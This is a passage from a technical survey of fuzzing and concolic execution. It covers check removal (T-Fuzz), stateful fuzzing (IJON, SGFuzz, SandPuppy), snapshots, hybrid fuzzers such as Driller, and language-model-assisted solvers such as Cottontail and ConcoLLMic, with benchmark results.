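*T-Fuzz* (Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer, 2018) extends the approach from checksums to any check that stops the fuzzer. It runs AFL until AFL stops finding new code. It then lists the branches that no input has taken, filters out those that seem to lead only to error handling, and makes copies of the program, each with one conditional jump reversed. It fuzzes these copies and alters them further when AFL gets stuck again.

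Removing a check is risky if the check keeps the program safe. In Peng and colleagues' example, a program stores four characters and asks the user for a position between 0 and 3. If the range check is reversed, position 305,419,896 makes the program read invalid memory and crash. The original program rejects that number, so the crash doesn't reveal a bug in it.

A safety check can also look exactly like a checksum test. Suppose a file contains some text and a number giving its length, and the program counts the characters and compares the count with that number. As with a checksum, one value comes straight from the file, the other depends on different bytes, and damaged files fail. But if the program reserves memory according to the stored number and then copies in all the text, the comparison prevents an overflow. Removing it would produce crashes that cannot happen in the real program.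 Those crashes would disappear once the file had the correct length, so testers can detect the wrongly removed check by running repaired files on the original program. Testers who remove checks by hand also need to do this.

T-Fuzz filters out false crashes. It collects the conditions the original program would impose along the path to the crash, adds the condition that causes the crash, and uses a solver to test whether they can all be true at once. In the example with four characters, no position can be both between 0 and 3 and equal to 305,419,896, so T-Fuzz discards the crash.

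In a sample of 15 programs, T-Fuzz produced an average of 2.8 alerts for every real bug, which is few enough for a person to examine. However, the filter wrongly rejected the real bug in three of those programs. It also rejected 15 of the 49 real bugs that T-Fuzz found in a version of `md5sum` with planted bugs, because the solver could not handle MD5. The filter therefore tends to fail on the hard checks that make removal useful.

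Even so, removing checks helped considerably. Peng and colleagues tested 296 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems, for 24 hours each. T-Fuzz found bugs in 166 of them and AFL in 105. Driller, which combines AFL with concolic execution, found bugs in 121, despite having twice as many processor cores. Of the 166 programs, 45 contained checks that were hard for a solver to satisfy.

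Driller also found bugs in ten programs where T-Fuzz found none. In three of these, a false crash stopped the altered program before it reached the real bug. In the other seven, T-Fuzz had too many altered copies to test within a day. It had the same problem with a version of the `who` utility that contained 2,136 planted bugs, each behind its own check. T-Fuzz made 578 altered copies and found 63 of the bugs in five hours, while Steelix, which tracks partial matches, had found 194.

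### When nobody can compute the right value

Anyone can compute a CRC, and its arithmetic is simple enough to work backwards from a required CRC to data that produces it. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is also easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a required hash to data that produces it.

If a file stores a hash of its own contents, a tester can recompute the hash after each mutation, just like a CRC. The virus database of ClamAV, an antivirus program, contains an MD5 hash that can be recomputed this way. A fixed hash inside the program is harder to satisfy, because the tester has to work backwards from the hash to an input that produces it. Keyed hashes and digital signatures are also difficult, because producing a valid one requires a secret key. TaintScope can bypass these checks while fuzzing, but it cannot generate a file with a valid signature.

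Testers who control the program can get past such checks. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers disable the checks during testing. Developers can also put their own test key in the program and sign every mutated file. A crash found this way may be a real bug even if an outsider cannot exploit it, because the legitimate signer could produce a faulty file or have the key stolen.

A tester cannot remove the check from a program they cannot change, such as one running on someone else's server. Removing it also doesn't help if the program uses the input to derive a key that decrypts its next instructions, because the wrong input would decrypt them into meaningless data.

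In these cases, no known search does meaningfully better than guessing. At 200 billion runs a day, finding an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash would take around $10^{63}$ years. Feedback would not help, because changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody has proved that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, one of the main open questions in computer science.

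Guessing is practical only when there are few plausible inputs. If the program hashes a four-digit PIN, the tester needs at most 10,000 tries, however strong the hash is.

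## Why does code coverage fail to lead a fuzzer into deep state?

A fuzzer that gets past every magic value and checksum can still miss a bug that depends on what happened earlier in the run. State is whatever a program keeps from earlier steps that affects later ones, such as whether a user has logged in or how full a buffer is. The earlier messages in a long conversation with an AI model are also state. The small server below has a bug that depends on state.

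```c
static char buf[4096];
static size_t used;
static int logged_in, active;

void handle(unsigned char type, const char *data) {   /* data holds 4,096 bytes */
    switch (type) {
    case LOGIN:
        logged_in = 1;
        break;
    case UPLOAD:
        if (!logged_in || active) break;
        memcpy(buf + used, data, sizeof(buf));
        used += sizeof(buf);
        active = 1;
        break;
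    case CANCEL:
        active = 0;                                   /* faulty: used keeps its value */
        break;
    }
}
```

The harness splits each input into messages and passes them to `handle` one at a time. The first upload after a login fills the buffer. Cancelling that upload allows another but leaves `used` at 4,096, so the next one writes past the end of the buffer. The shortest input that triggers the bug is login, upload, cancel, upload.

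Suppose the corpus already contains "cancel", "login, upload" and "login, upload, upload". The fuzzer generates "login, upload, cancel", which is one message away from the crash. This run crosses only edges that earlier inputs crossed, and none of them more often, so the fuzzer discards the input. To trigger the bug from "login, upload", it has to append both missing messages at once.

If the full server accepts 20 kinds of message and the fuzzer appends them at random, finding two correct messages in a row takes about 400 runs. It would take about 40 if the fuzzer kept the input that contained the first correct message. The gap grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Finding six correct messages that open no new edges takes 64 million runs, or 18 hours at 1,000 runs a second, while a fuzzer that kept each correct step would need 120.

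Edge coverage records which block runs directly after which, but this server returns to the same loop after every message, so a run crosses the same edges whether the cancel comes before or after the upload. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in H2O, a web server that must receive a request's header before its data. A fuzzer that has sent them in the wrong order has already covered both handlers, so sending them in the right order adds no coverage until the fuzzer also reaches the code that processes the data.

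They also found a real bug in Live555, a streaming-media library, that is much like the one above. A client sets up a stream, plays it, then sets it up and plays it again. The second round restarts the file parser without properly resetting the number of bytes read, so the parser misreads the file header and the program aborts.

### Counts above the top bucket

Repetition causes a similar difficulty. AFL sorts edge counts into coarse ranges called buckets, and the top bucket is 128 or more. A program might keep a 16-bit count of the records in a file and crash when the 65,536th record makes the count wrap around to zero. AFL keeps the first file it generates in each bucket, so it can build up to a file with 128 records. If it then doubles that file to 256 records, the count stays in the top bucket and AFL discards the result. It would have to double the file nine times in a single run to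 reach 65,536. Two long-lived bugs, in the video library FFmpeg and the PDF library Poppler, depended on counters like this.

AFL also can't distinguish a length of 10 from a length of 4,000 until a comparison in the program gives different results for them, and often the bug is that this comparison is missing.

### Input shadowing

A fuzzer that keeps only inputs with new coverage can discard better starting points because earlier inputs have already crossed the same edges. Schiller, Xu and colleagues call this input shadowing in *Novelty Not Found* (2025). They ran fuzzers repeatedly on the same programs and found that the runs covered overlapping code but executed the blocks with different frequencies. Each run had stored its own set of inputs and spent its time testing inputs close to them.

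Their remedy is to restart the fuzzer periodically, so that different inputs can be the first to reach each edge. In the server example, a restarted fuzzer might generate "login, upload, cancel" before any other input with a cancel in it. It would then store that input, because the cancel handler would still be new. On 15 programs, restarting the fuzzer raised average coverage and helped it find more bugs and trigger them more reliably.

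Schiller uses the result in his dissertation, *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing*, to argue that small practical changes can outperform increasingly complex algorithms. He also benchmarked six years of AFL++ versions there and found no consistent improvement. But a restart changes only which inputs the fuzzer stores, not what coverage records, so even after a restart the fuzzer can reach a bug behind six unrecorded steps only by luck.

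### Annotating the state

A person who understands the program can add the missing information. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2020), in *IJON*, let an analyst mark variables in the source code whose values the fuzzer should treat as coverage. An annotation is usually one line, according to RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the tool's documentation. In the server, this line at the end of `handle` would be enough:

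```c
IJON_SET(hash_int(active, used));
```

The pair of values starts at (0, 0) and becomes (1, 4096) after the upload. A cancel then changes it to (0, 4096). No earlier input has produced that pair, so the fuzzer keeps "login, upload, cancel" and needs only one more message. For the record counter, `IJON_MAX(count)` would make the fuzzer keep each input that reaches a new highest count, including every doubling beyond 128.

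*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a maze in which each input character moves a player one square. A fuzzer covers the code for all four directions almost immediately, and after that edge coverage is the same whether the player is at the start or one step from the goal. An annotation on the coordinates makes every newly visited square count as progress.

The video game *Super Mario Bros.* is a larger version of the same test, with button presses as the input. In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues gave AFL three attempts of up to 200 hours at each of 32 levels, and it finished four levels at least once. They credit IJON with finishing 28. One of the four levels IJON did not finish is impossible, because the modified game lacks a move that the level requires. In the Cyber Grand Challenge programs, IJON also found ten bugs that AFL, REDQUEEN, T-Fuzz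 and the concolic fuzzer QSYM had missed.

### Finding the state variables automatically

Annotation takes time and knowledge of the code. Ba and colleagues noticed that programmers often do part of this work already by naming a protocol's states. All 50 widely used protocol implementations they examined stored their state as named constants, and 44 used enumerated types, which in C are lists of named constants such as IDLE, RECEIVING_HEADERS and RECEIVING_BODY.

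The fuzzer SGFuzz finds every variable of an enumerated type and logs each value the program assigns to it. It arranges the sequences of values in a tree, where each path from the root is one history of states. SGFuzz keeps any input that adds a node to the tree in its corpus, even if the input covers no new code. It spends more time on inputs that pass through rarely visited nodes, and first mutates the bytes whose change produced a new node.

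Ba and colleagues built SGFuzz on libFuzzer and ran both on eight programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. The table gives averages for five of the programs.

| Program | State sequences, libFuzzer | State sequences, SGFuzz | Branches, libFuzzer | Branches, SGFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 71 | 1,849 | 2,879 | 3,051 |
| Curl | 150 | 14,631 | 19,262 | 19,942 |
| OpenSSL | 24 | 33 | 12,463 | 12,611 |
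| DCMTK | 189 | 6,737 | 6,042 | 6,101 |
| Gstreamer | 49 | 4,067 | 63,280 | 61,699 |

SGFuzz went through 97 times as many state sequences on Curl, a tool for transferring data, but covered only 3.5 per cent more branches. Code coverage can therefore be nearly complete while most of a program's states remain untested. Counting state sequences favours SGFuzz, though, because it is designed to increase that count.

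SGFuzz's advantage is smaller when measured by bugs, which are a fairer measure. It found known bugs that depend on state about twice as fast as libFuzzer. It triggered one OpenSSL bug in 10 of 20 runs, while libFuzzer triggered it in none. Both fuzzers missed the same two of the seven known bugs in every run. SGFuzz also found 12 new bugs, ten of which depend on state. LibFuzzer could trigger three of the 12, and a version with IJON's feedback on the same variables could trigger five.

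Storing the additional inputs accounts for only part of the gain. With the tree alone, SGFuzz covered 4.4 times as many state sequences as libFuzzer. Choosing inputs by how rare their states were raised this to 22 times, and choosing which bytes to mutate raised it to 34 times.

AFLNet, an earlier fuzzer for network servers, mutates sequences of messages and treats the response codes in the server's replies as states. This requires no analysis of the source code, but it fails when the replies don't reflect the server's state, as in H2O. AFLNet also restarts the server for every sequence. On the media server OwnTone, it ran fewer than 10 inputs a second, while SGFuzz ran more than 1,000. AFLNet triggered none of the 12 new bugs within 23 hours. Two of SGFuzz's four developers had also worked on AFLNet, so unfamiliarity with the older tool probably doesn't explain its poor results.

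Much of a program's state is in ordinary integers, which SGFuzz ignores. SandPuppy, the fuzzer that Paliath and colleagues built, picks these out by their behaviour:

1. It fuzzes the program for an hour while logging every value that each integer variable takes.
2. It drops constants, true-or-false flags and counters that always cover the same range. It keeps variables that behave like message types, counters whose range depends on the input, and pairs of variables that the program changes together, such as coordinates.
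3. It builds several versions of the program, each of which rewards different variables: new orders of message types, higher counts or new combinations of a pair.
4. It fuzzes these versions in parallel, shares the inputs between them, and uses the results to look for more variables.

In the programs Paliath and colleagues compared, SandPuppy selected every variable that IJON's developers had annotated by hand. It also finished 30 of the 32 Mario levels. In libtpms, which emulates a security chip, it reached the code that responds to five failed authorisations in a row. It generated 2,998 distinct command sequences, only 11 per cent more than REDQUEEN. If commands with different parameter sizes count separately, SandPuppy generated 119,278 and REDQUEEN 3,379, but SandPuppy was rewarding variation in those sizes.

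In PcapPlusPlus, a library for network traffic, SandPuppy found 10 of 11 previously unknown bugs, and the much simpler laf-intel found nine. One of the two bugs that only SandPuppy found was a buffer overflow. Every fuzzer reached the faulty code, but only SandPuppy triggered the overflow, because it tracked the length that the program had calculated.

### The price of finer feedback

A fuzzer could get more detailed feedback by recording more than which edges run. It could add the call stack, the list of functions currently waiting for others to return, so that the same edge counts separately for each chain of callers. It could also add every value the program loads from or stores in memory. Fioraldi reports that coverage of memory values approximates the program's state better than code coverage does, but finds bugs less efficiently because the number of distinguishable behaviours grows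 too quickly. The corpus can overfill with inputs that differ only in some irrelevant number, much as it can with rewards for partial matches.

His own fuzzer, InvsCov, is a compromise. It learns relations between variables that have held at a given place in the program in every run so far, and treats an edge as new when an input breaks one of them. For example, if a length has always been below a certain limit, the first input to exceed that limit counts as new, but one that only changes the length from 10 to 11, still below the limit, does not. This helped find bugs in some programs but not all.

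Even one badly chosen variable can slow SGFuzz down. Gstreamer was the only program in the table where SGFuzz covered fewer branches than libFuzzer. One of its enumerated variables holds a confidence score, from 1 to 100, for a guess at the media type. The score changes constantly, and SGFuzz stored inputs for one sequence of scores after another. After Ba and colleagues excluded the variable, SGFuzz took about 12 hours to reach the coverage that libFuzzer reached in 23.

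No rule determines in advance which variables are worth tracking. When Paliath and colleagues stopped rewarding the fuzzer for new orders of message types in libtpms, the number of distinct message sequences, counting differences in parameter size, fell from 13,964 to 1,013. But the same change in libpng, an image library, raised code coverage from 32.1 to 34.5 per cent.

Vadayath and colleagues tested annotations on Magma, a benchmark of real programs with planted bugs modelled on past ones. They used language models to annotate functions containing 72 bugs that AFL++ could reach, and ran each configuration ten times for 24 hours. AFL++ triggered 38 of the bugs without annotations, 34 with the language models' annotations, and 37 with handwritten ones. Handwritten annotations did not help either, so the language models were not the main problem. On *Super Mario Bros.*, a language model's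 annotations had performed about as well as IJON's own.

These differences are too small to show that annotations are harmful, since some bugs were found in only a few of the ten runs. But annotations brought no overall gain, even though they were right beside the planted bugs, which should have made the test easier for them.

Magma also counts how often a fuzzer runs each piece of faulty code, and these counts suggest why. In OpenSSL, the fuzzer with hand-written annotations reached one bug over a billion times per run without triggering it, compared with 18 million times for plain AFL++. Meanwhile, it took hours longer to trigger another bug. In an image library, it reached a bug 4 million times before triggering it and about 60 million times afterward, because the annotation kept rewarding inputs that revealed nothing new. Other annotations added nothing. Of 2,995 stored inputs that reached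 one SQLite bug, 2,978 gave the annotated variable the same value.

Mario has a single goal, and his position shows how far he is from it. A library, by contrast, has many places where something might be wrong, and a variable near a bug does not necessarily show how close the program is to failing. Annotating one SQLite bug at a time did not consistently help either. *Following Dragons* (2026) describes how to derive annotations from code reviews, where developers have already discussed which parts of the program worry them. This may improve the choice of variables, but the fuzzer would still have to divide its time among the annotations.

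### Starting from a snapshot

Snapshots instead reduce the time each attempt at a deep state takes. *Snappy* (2022) identifies re-execution as a basic bottleneck in fuzzing, since a fuzzer normally runs the program from the start for every input, even when inputs differ only near the end. A snapshot fuzzer saves the program's memory at some point and restores it for each new test. Nyx-Net, a fuzzer for network services, saves a whole virtual machine partway through a sequence of messages and then mutates only the messages that follow.

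If the set-up takes $s$ seconds, the test takes $t$ and restoring the snapshot takes $r$, the speed-up over a long campaign is

$$\frac{s+t}{r+t}.$$

Suppose starting a server and logging in takes 10 seconds, and each test then takes 10 milliseconds. Without a snapshot, a fuzzer runs about 8,600 tests a day. With a snapshot that restores instantly, it runs 8.6 million, about 1,000 times as many. If each restore takes another 10 milliseconds, it runs 4.3 million, about 500 times as many as without a snapshot.

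Like extra computers, though, snapshots speed up the search only by a fixed factor. With 20 kinds of message, two more unrecorded steps make the search 400 times as long, which uses up most of the gain. The choice of snapshot also matters, because a fuzzer that takes snapshots only from its stored inputs will never start from "login, upload, cancel" if it has discarded that input.

Restoring a snapshot also erases anything that builds up slowly, such as memory the program never frees. SGFuzz instead keeps the same process running from one input to the next. Three of the new bugs it found came from state that built up this way. Such a crash may depend on any earlier input, so SGFuzz can save them all, and the tester then has to narrow them down to the few needed to cause the crash.

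## Can a constraint solver find the inputs that chance misses?

State feedback and snapshots help a fuzzer choose where to mutate, but it still has to hit the right bytes by luck. A tester can also calculate those bytes with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of conditions true. Each branch that depends on the input tests one such condition. The solver often takes a fraction of a second to find a value that random mutation would take weeks to hit.

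Symbolic execution is the oldest way to collect the conditions. It runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, so a variable might hold the expression $3x + 7$ instead of 10. At a branch that could go either way, it copies the program's state and follows both sides. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on a real input and works out the same expressions alongside, so it follows one path at a time. Take this function, whose two numbers come from the input:

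```c
void f(uint32_t x, uint32_t y) {
    if (3 * x + 7 == 1000)
        if (y - x == 50)
            bug();
}
```

Guessing both numbers at random triggers the bug about once in 18 billion billion tries. Concolic execution needs three runs in this example, where both numbers start at 1.

| Run | Input | Conditions that held | Formula for the next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, y = 1 | 3x + 7 ≠ 1000 | 3x + 7 = 1000 |
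| 2 | x = 331, y = 1 | 3x + 7 = 1000 and y − x ≠ 50 | 3x + 7 = 1000 and y − x = 50 |
| 3 | x = 331, y = 381 | 3x + 7 = 1000 and y − x = 50 | none, because the bug occurs |

The conditions that held during a run make up its path condition. If a run passed $k$ branches with outcomes $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the tool can aim for the other side of branch $i$ by keeping the earlier outcomes and negating that one:

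$$c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_{i-1} \wedge \neg c_i$$

One run therefore yields up to $k$ new formulas. An exact formula with no solution proves that no input can take that route, which no amount of fuzzing could prove.

Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s. In 2005, DART, by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, added a real run of the program. CUTE extended the method to data structures the same year and named it "concolic". Microsoft built SAGE to apply it to large compiled programs. KLEE, from 2008, is purely symbolic. *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the leading tool of its kind.

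### Path explosion

The function above has only three paths, but the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the number of branches. University of Maryland's *Concolic Execution* (2026), a set of course slides, describes a function that tests in turn whether `a > 1`, `b > 10` and `c > 20`. The tests are independent, so there are eight paths. Thirty such branches give $2^{30}$ paths, or about 1.07 billion. At one path per second, solving for an input for each would take 34 years.

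Loops can make the number of paths unlimited. A program that reads characters until it meets a zero byte has a different path for every possible length. If the loop also tests each character, every additional character doubles the number of paths. *Analyzing large programs using concolic execution*, part of the documentation for the symbolic execution tool S2E, warns that the rules for choosing paths may keep selecting ones that never leave such a loop.

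*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that reads 100 characters and calls a vulnerable function if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Symbolic execution splits in two at every character, giving $2^{100}$ paths, or about $10^{30}$. Only one path in five million has exactly 25 Bs.

A coverage-guided fuzzer avoids this explosion because it does not track each path separately. AFL records how often the run crossed the edge for a B, wherever the Bs were, so all those paths fall into a few ranges of counts. It can store a file with one B, then two, and so on up to 16. But counts from 16 to 31 fall in the same range, so AFL does not keep a file just because its count is closer to 25. From a file with 16 Bs, it has to add exactly nine in one round of mutation.

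Merging also hides combinations of branches. In the Maryland example, one input that passes all three tests and another that fails all three will cover both sides of every test, but leave six of the eight paths untested. If the program crashes only when `a` and `c` are large and `b` is small, the fuzzer can reach full edge coverage before trying that combination. With 30 branches, two inputs can cover every edge and leave more than a billion paths untested.

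### Conditions that defeat the solver

A solver may fail to find an input even for a single path. Cryptographic hashes and other one-way functions are the clearest example, but ordinary code can also be too hard to solve.

Luo and colleagues use one short program from a collection of floating-point tests to illustrate several difficulties. The program reads two numbers as text, converts them to 32-bit floating-point, and steps through every representable value between them. It reports a bug if there are no more than 20. From the starting inputs 1.00 and 1.00001, the loop runs 84 times, and each pass adds conditions. The resulting formula has hundreds of clauses and is far longer than the program. Solvers also treat a floating-point number as 32 separate bits, so each clause expands further.

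Standard KLEE does not adequately support such formulas. A special version, KLEE-Float, can find this bug, but it took more than ten months to build and still fails on some higher-precision numbers.

Large inputs also lengthen formulas, because a program usually tests each byte it reads. The path condition of a run through a large program can contain thousands of variables and conditions. According to S2E's documentation, calls to the solver may become slower as a path gets deeper. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

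The solver also usually returns an input of the same length as the tool's starting input, because the tool creates one symbol for each existing byte. In the server example above, the tool could change the messages in "login, upload" but could not append the "cancel" and "upload" that trigger the overflow unless someone gave it a longer starting input.

Programs also call code that the tool cannot turn into formulas, such as the operating system or a library available only in compiled form. The conversion from text to a number in the floating-point example is one such call. The tester can supply the library's code, which adds a lot of irrelevant detail, or write a simplified model of the function by hand. The tool can also substitute the value that the call returned in the real run. If the text "1.00" produced the number 1, the tool treats 1 as a constant. This keeps the formula simple, but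 the solver can no longer change that number, so it may be unable to flip the branch.

### Calling the solver when the fuzzer stalls

Fuzzers are fast but get stuck on exact values, while concolic execution can work out exact values but gets lost among paths. Hybrid fuzzing combines them. In Driller, AFL does most of the work:

1. AFL fuzzes the program until a set number of mutations, which depends on the length of the input, has produced no new edge.
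2. Driller takes the stored inputs that were the first to cross some edge or to enter a new range of loop counts. It traces each one symbolically, with every input byte fixed at its actual value, so there is only one path to follow.
3. At each branch, it checks whether the other side would be an edge that AFL has never crossed. If so, it unfixes the bytes and asks the solver for an input that follows the same path up to there and then takes the other side.
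4. It explores a small area of code beyond the new edge, so that AFL does not immediately get stuck again.
5. It gives the new inputs to AFL, which resumes fuzzing.

The number of solver calls now depends on how many untaken edges branch off AFL's stored paths, not on how many paths the program has.

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, for up to 24 hours each. AFL alone crashed 68 of them, and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, including six that neither method had crashed on its own, and matched the score of the contest's best team.

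The solver made a difference in few programs. AFL got stuck on 41 of the 58 programs it could not crash. The solver produced 101 new inputs for 13 of those 41 and none for the other 28. Those inputs led to nine additional crashes. The solver never ran on the remaining 17 programs, because AFL kept finding new edges in them without finding a crash.

In the 13 programs where the solver helped, AFL's initial run accounted for 28 per cent of the edges that Driller eventually covered. The solver's few inputs added 15 per cent, and AFL found the other 57 per cent by mutating those inputs.

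One of these programs checks designs for electrical circuits. AFL stalled after covering 58 blocks of code, because the program requires the number 13980 or 809110 before it does anything else. The solver supplied both numbers. AFL soon stalled at another check, and a second call to the solver let it cover 271 more blocks. A third call produced valid codes for circuit components, which let AFL reach another 74. About two and a quarter hours after the start, AFL found an input that crashed the program.

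AFL alone and Driller each had four processor cores per tested program for fuzzing, but Driller could also use a shared pool of 64 cores for its solver. More cores would hardly have helped AFL guess 32-bit constants. However, a method published three years later, which copies the expected value into the input, would probably have passed many of the same checks with less computation.

### Cheaper traces and better targets

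Driller traces a program by translating its machine code into an intermediate language and interpreting that, which is slow. QSYM, a hybrid fuzzer from 2018, works directly on the machine instructions and symbolically executes only those that handle input data. It also doesn't require every formula to be exact. If the solver can't satisfy the full path condition, QSYM has it solve only the condition at the branch to be flipped. The resulting input may leave the path before that branch, but running it takes almost no time, and the fuzzer discards it if it is useless.

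SymCC, from 2020, compiles the symbolic tracking into the program, so it needs no interpreter. Luo and colleagues ran it on `bc`, a calculator program, and it generated more than 700 different inputs in a minute.

Even with faster tracing, a hybrid fuzzer still has to choose which branches to solve for. Driller tries to reach any uncrossed edge, although most lead to correct code. SAVIOR, another hybrid fuzzer from 2020, uses a sanitizer to mark operations that could go wrong, such as arithmetic that might overflow. It prioritizes inputs whose paths pass untaken branches leading towards many marked operations. When a run reaches a marked operation, SAVIOR uses the solver to look for an input that follows the same path and makes the operation fail.

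Solving for the error condition itself can find bugs that branch coverage cannot lead to. The earlier example, `100 / (x - 7919)`, contains no branch to flip, so an ordinary concolic tool would not solve for 7919. A tool that adds the condition $x - 7919 = 0$ at the division finds that value immediately.

### When is a slow test worth its price?

If calculating each input takes long enough, a tester does better to spend the time on random inputs. Marcel Böhme and Soumya Paul made this argument precise in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014). They divide a program's possible inputs into $k$ groups, where either all the inputs in a group fail or none do. An idealised systematic method tests exactly one input from each group, in random order. Each of its tests takes $c$ times as long as a random test.

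Suppose the aim is to check groups that together contain a share $x$ of all inputs. On average the systematic method needs $xk$ tests, which take as long as $cxk$ random ones. For random testing, the chance that $n$ tests all miss a group of size $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, so that group contributes $p(1-p)^n$ to the share still unchecked. Whatever $p$ is, this is less than $1/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. All $k$ groups together contribute less than $k/(en)$, so $n = k/(e(1-x))$ random tests are enough. Random testing is therefore faster on average whenever

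$$c > \frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}.$$

A systematic method is slower than random testing at checking 90 per cent of inputs if each of its tests takes more than about 4.1 times as long as a random one, regardless of the number of groups. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is about 41 milliseconds, which leaves little time for solving formulas.

The limit rises steeply with the share of inputs to be checked. It is 37 times for 99 per cent of inputs and about 370 million times for all but a billionth of them. A deep bug lies in that last tiny share, so the argument does not favour random testing there.

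Suppose a program has 10,000 paths, one of which contains a bug. A fuzzer without feedback makes 1,000 runs a second, while a concolic tool needs ten seconds for each new path. The concolic tool finds the bug after 5,000 paths on average, or 14 hours. The fuzzer needs 17 minutes if one random input in a million triggers the bug, but 50 days if the bug is behind a four-byte magic value. The two methods are equally fast when one input in 50 million triggers the bug.

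Path explosion can reverse the result again. With ten more independent branches, the program has about ten million paths, and the concolic tool's average time rises from 14 hours to 1.6 years. The fuzzer would then be faster even with the four-byte value, assuming the new branches don't affect the bug. Coverage feedback also affects the comparison, usually in the fuzzer's favor.

Böhme and Paul conclude that a tester should start with random tests and switch to the systematic method when it is expected to find more errors per unit of time. Driller's rule of waiting until AFL gets stuck is a rough version of this.

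### Replacing or assisting the solver with a language model

A constraint solver satisfies only the formula it receives. In *Cottontail*, Tu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that this wastes most of the solver's work on programs that read structured text. They ran SymCC on four libraries for XML, SQL, JavaScript and JSON, and solved the path conditions with Z3, a widely used solver. The parsers rejected between 85.3 and 99.9 per cent of the resulting inputs because they were not valid text in the required format. In one case, the solver changed "return" to "r9turn" in a JavaScript file.

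The tool Cottontail gives the condition and the original file to a language model. The model chooses a character that meets the condition, then rewrites the text around it so that the whole file is valid. Unlike the solver's output, the new text can be longer or shorter than the original. Because models make mistakes, Cottontail checks every answer against the formula and uses the ordinary solver's value if the answer fails.

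Tu and colleagues compared Cottontail with SymCC, which they built it on, and with Marco, another concolic tool. For each of eight libraries, every tool had 12 hours and the same starting files.

| | SymCC | Marco | Cottontail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered, all eight libraries | 42,524 | 43,334 | 49,535 |
| Branches covered, all eight libraries | 25,112 | 26,212 | 29,121 |
| Inputs accepted by the parser in Libxml2 | 4.7% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
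| New vulnerabilities found | 4 | 1 | 6 |

By these totals Cottontail covered 16.5 per cent more lines than SymCC. Tu and colleagues give 14.15 per cent, apparently because they divided the difference by Cottontail's total instead of SymCC's. One JavaScript engine, QuickJS, accounts for 44 per cent of the gain, while on the two JSON libraries Cottontail covered only about 6 per cent more lines than SymCC. Cottontail used a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, which cost 78 cents an hour.

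Luo and colleagues use a language model for more of the process. Their tool, ConcoLLMic, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert logging lines into the source code, so that each run prints which blocks it executed. An agent built on the same model then reads the code with the unexecuted blocks cut out and chooses one of those blocks as a target. It describes what an input must do to reach it, using a formula, program code or plain English. Another agent looks for such an input, and can write and run short programs or call Z3 to help. ConcoLLMic runs the program on the resulting input and keeps the input if it reaches the target or any other new code.

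For the floating-point program, the description is that the two numbers must have fewer than 20 representable values between them. On 26 small floating-point programs, ConcoLLMic covered 78 per cent of branches on average. KLEE-Float, the version of KLEE built for such code, covered 65 per cent, and standard KLEE covered 38 per cent. ConcoLLMic took about ten times as long as KLEE-Float and cost a dollar per program.

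It can also handle branches that depend on calls outside the program. In `bc`, one branch runs only if a request to the operating system for memory fails, which almost never happens in a test. The agent wrote a replacement for the memory allocation function that fails from the thirtieth call onwards, compiled it, and ran `bc` with it.

On eight real C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic covered on average 115 to 233 per cent more branches than each of four symbolic and concolic tools, and 81 per cent more than AFL++. The other tools ran for 48 hours, while ConcoLLMic stopped once it had gone half an hour without progress, which took a few hours. AFL++ did better on one program, a library that reads YAML files.

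Better solving explains only part of this lead. ConcoLLMic could vary command-line options, network messages and the program's environment, while the other tools could vary these only partly or not at all. None of the symbolic tools supported the network library in the test. ConcoLLMic's language model had probably also seen many of the programs in training. Luo and colleagues therefore included two that appeared after its training data ended, and report no drop in performance. But on one of them, ConcoLLMic's coverage was statistically indistinguishable from SymCC's.

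On average, each input took ConcoLLMic 69 seconds and cost 21 cents, which makes the tool about 800 times slower than SymCC on `bc`. A fuzzer at 1,000 runs a second makes 69,000 runs in that time. But ConcoLLMic needed only 31 inputs on average to match the coverage that the best symbolic or concolic tool reached on each program in 48 hours. Those inputs took 32 minutes and cost about six dollars.

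Such prices are harder to justify for larger codebases. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that relying on agent reasoning alone is unaffordable for repositories of a million lines, and that running the program is much cheaper. Luo and colleagues suggest combining ConcoLLMic with a fuzzer, as Driller combines a fuzzer with a solver. Combining them is hard because the fuzzer AFL++ cannot use a test that includes a replacement memory allocator.

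Language models have so far helped less with choosing among paths. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) proposes using them for this. But when Luo and colleagues let a model pick which stored input to explore next, they found no significant difference from conventional rules such as always continuing with the deepest path.

About a quarter of ConcoLLMic's inputs missed the code they were aimed at. Luo and colleagues examined 50 misses in `oggenc`, an audio encoder. In 36 per cent, no input could have reached the target, for instance because that code was not compiled into the program. In another 30 per cent, the program hit a different bug on the way. ConcoLLMic's agents were at fault in 30 per cent, mostly because they had described the path wrongly, and the rest ran out of time.

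ConcoLLMic found 11 previously unknown bugs, including six that none of the other tools found. It missed a bug in krep, a text-search program, that a variant of KLEE did find. ConcoLLMic had reached the faulty code but did not generate the values that trigger the failure. Luo and colleagues attribute this to asking the model to cover new code rather than to look for inputs that would break it.

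## What does a fuzzer gain from knowing the structure of its input?

Random mutation often breaks structured text, much as the solver did when it changed "return" to "r9turn". Take this 19-byte JavaScript statement:

```js
while (i < 10) i++;
```

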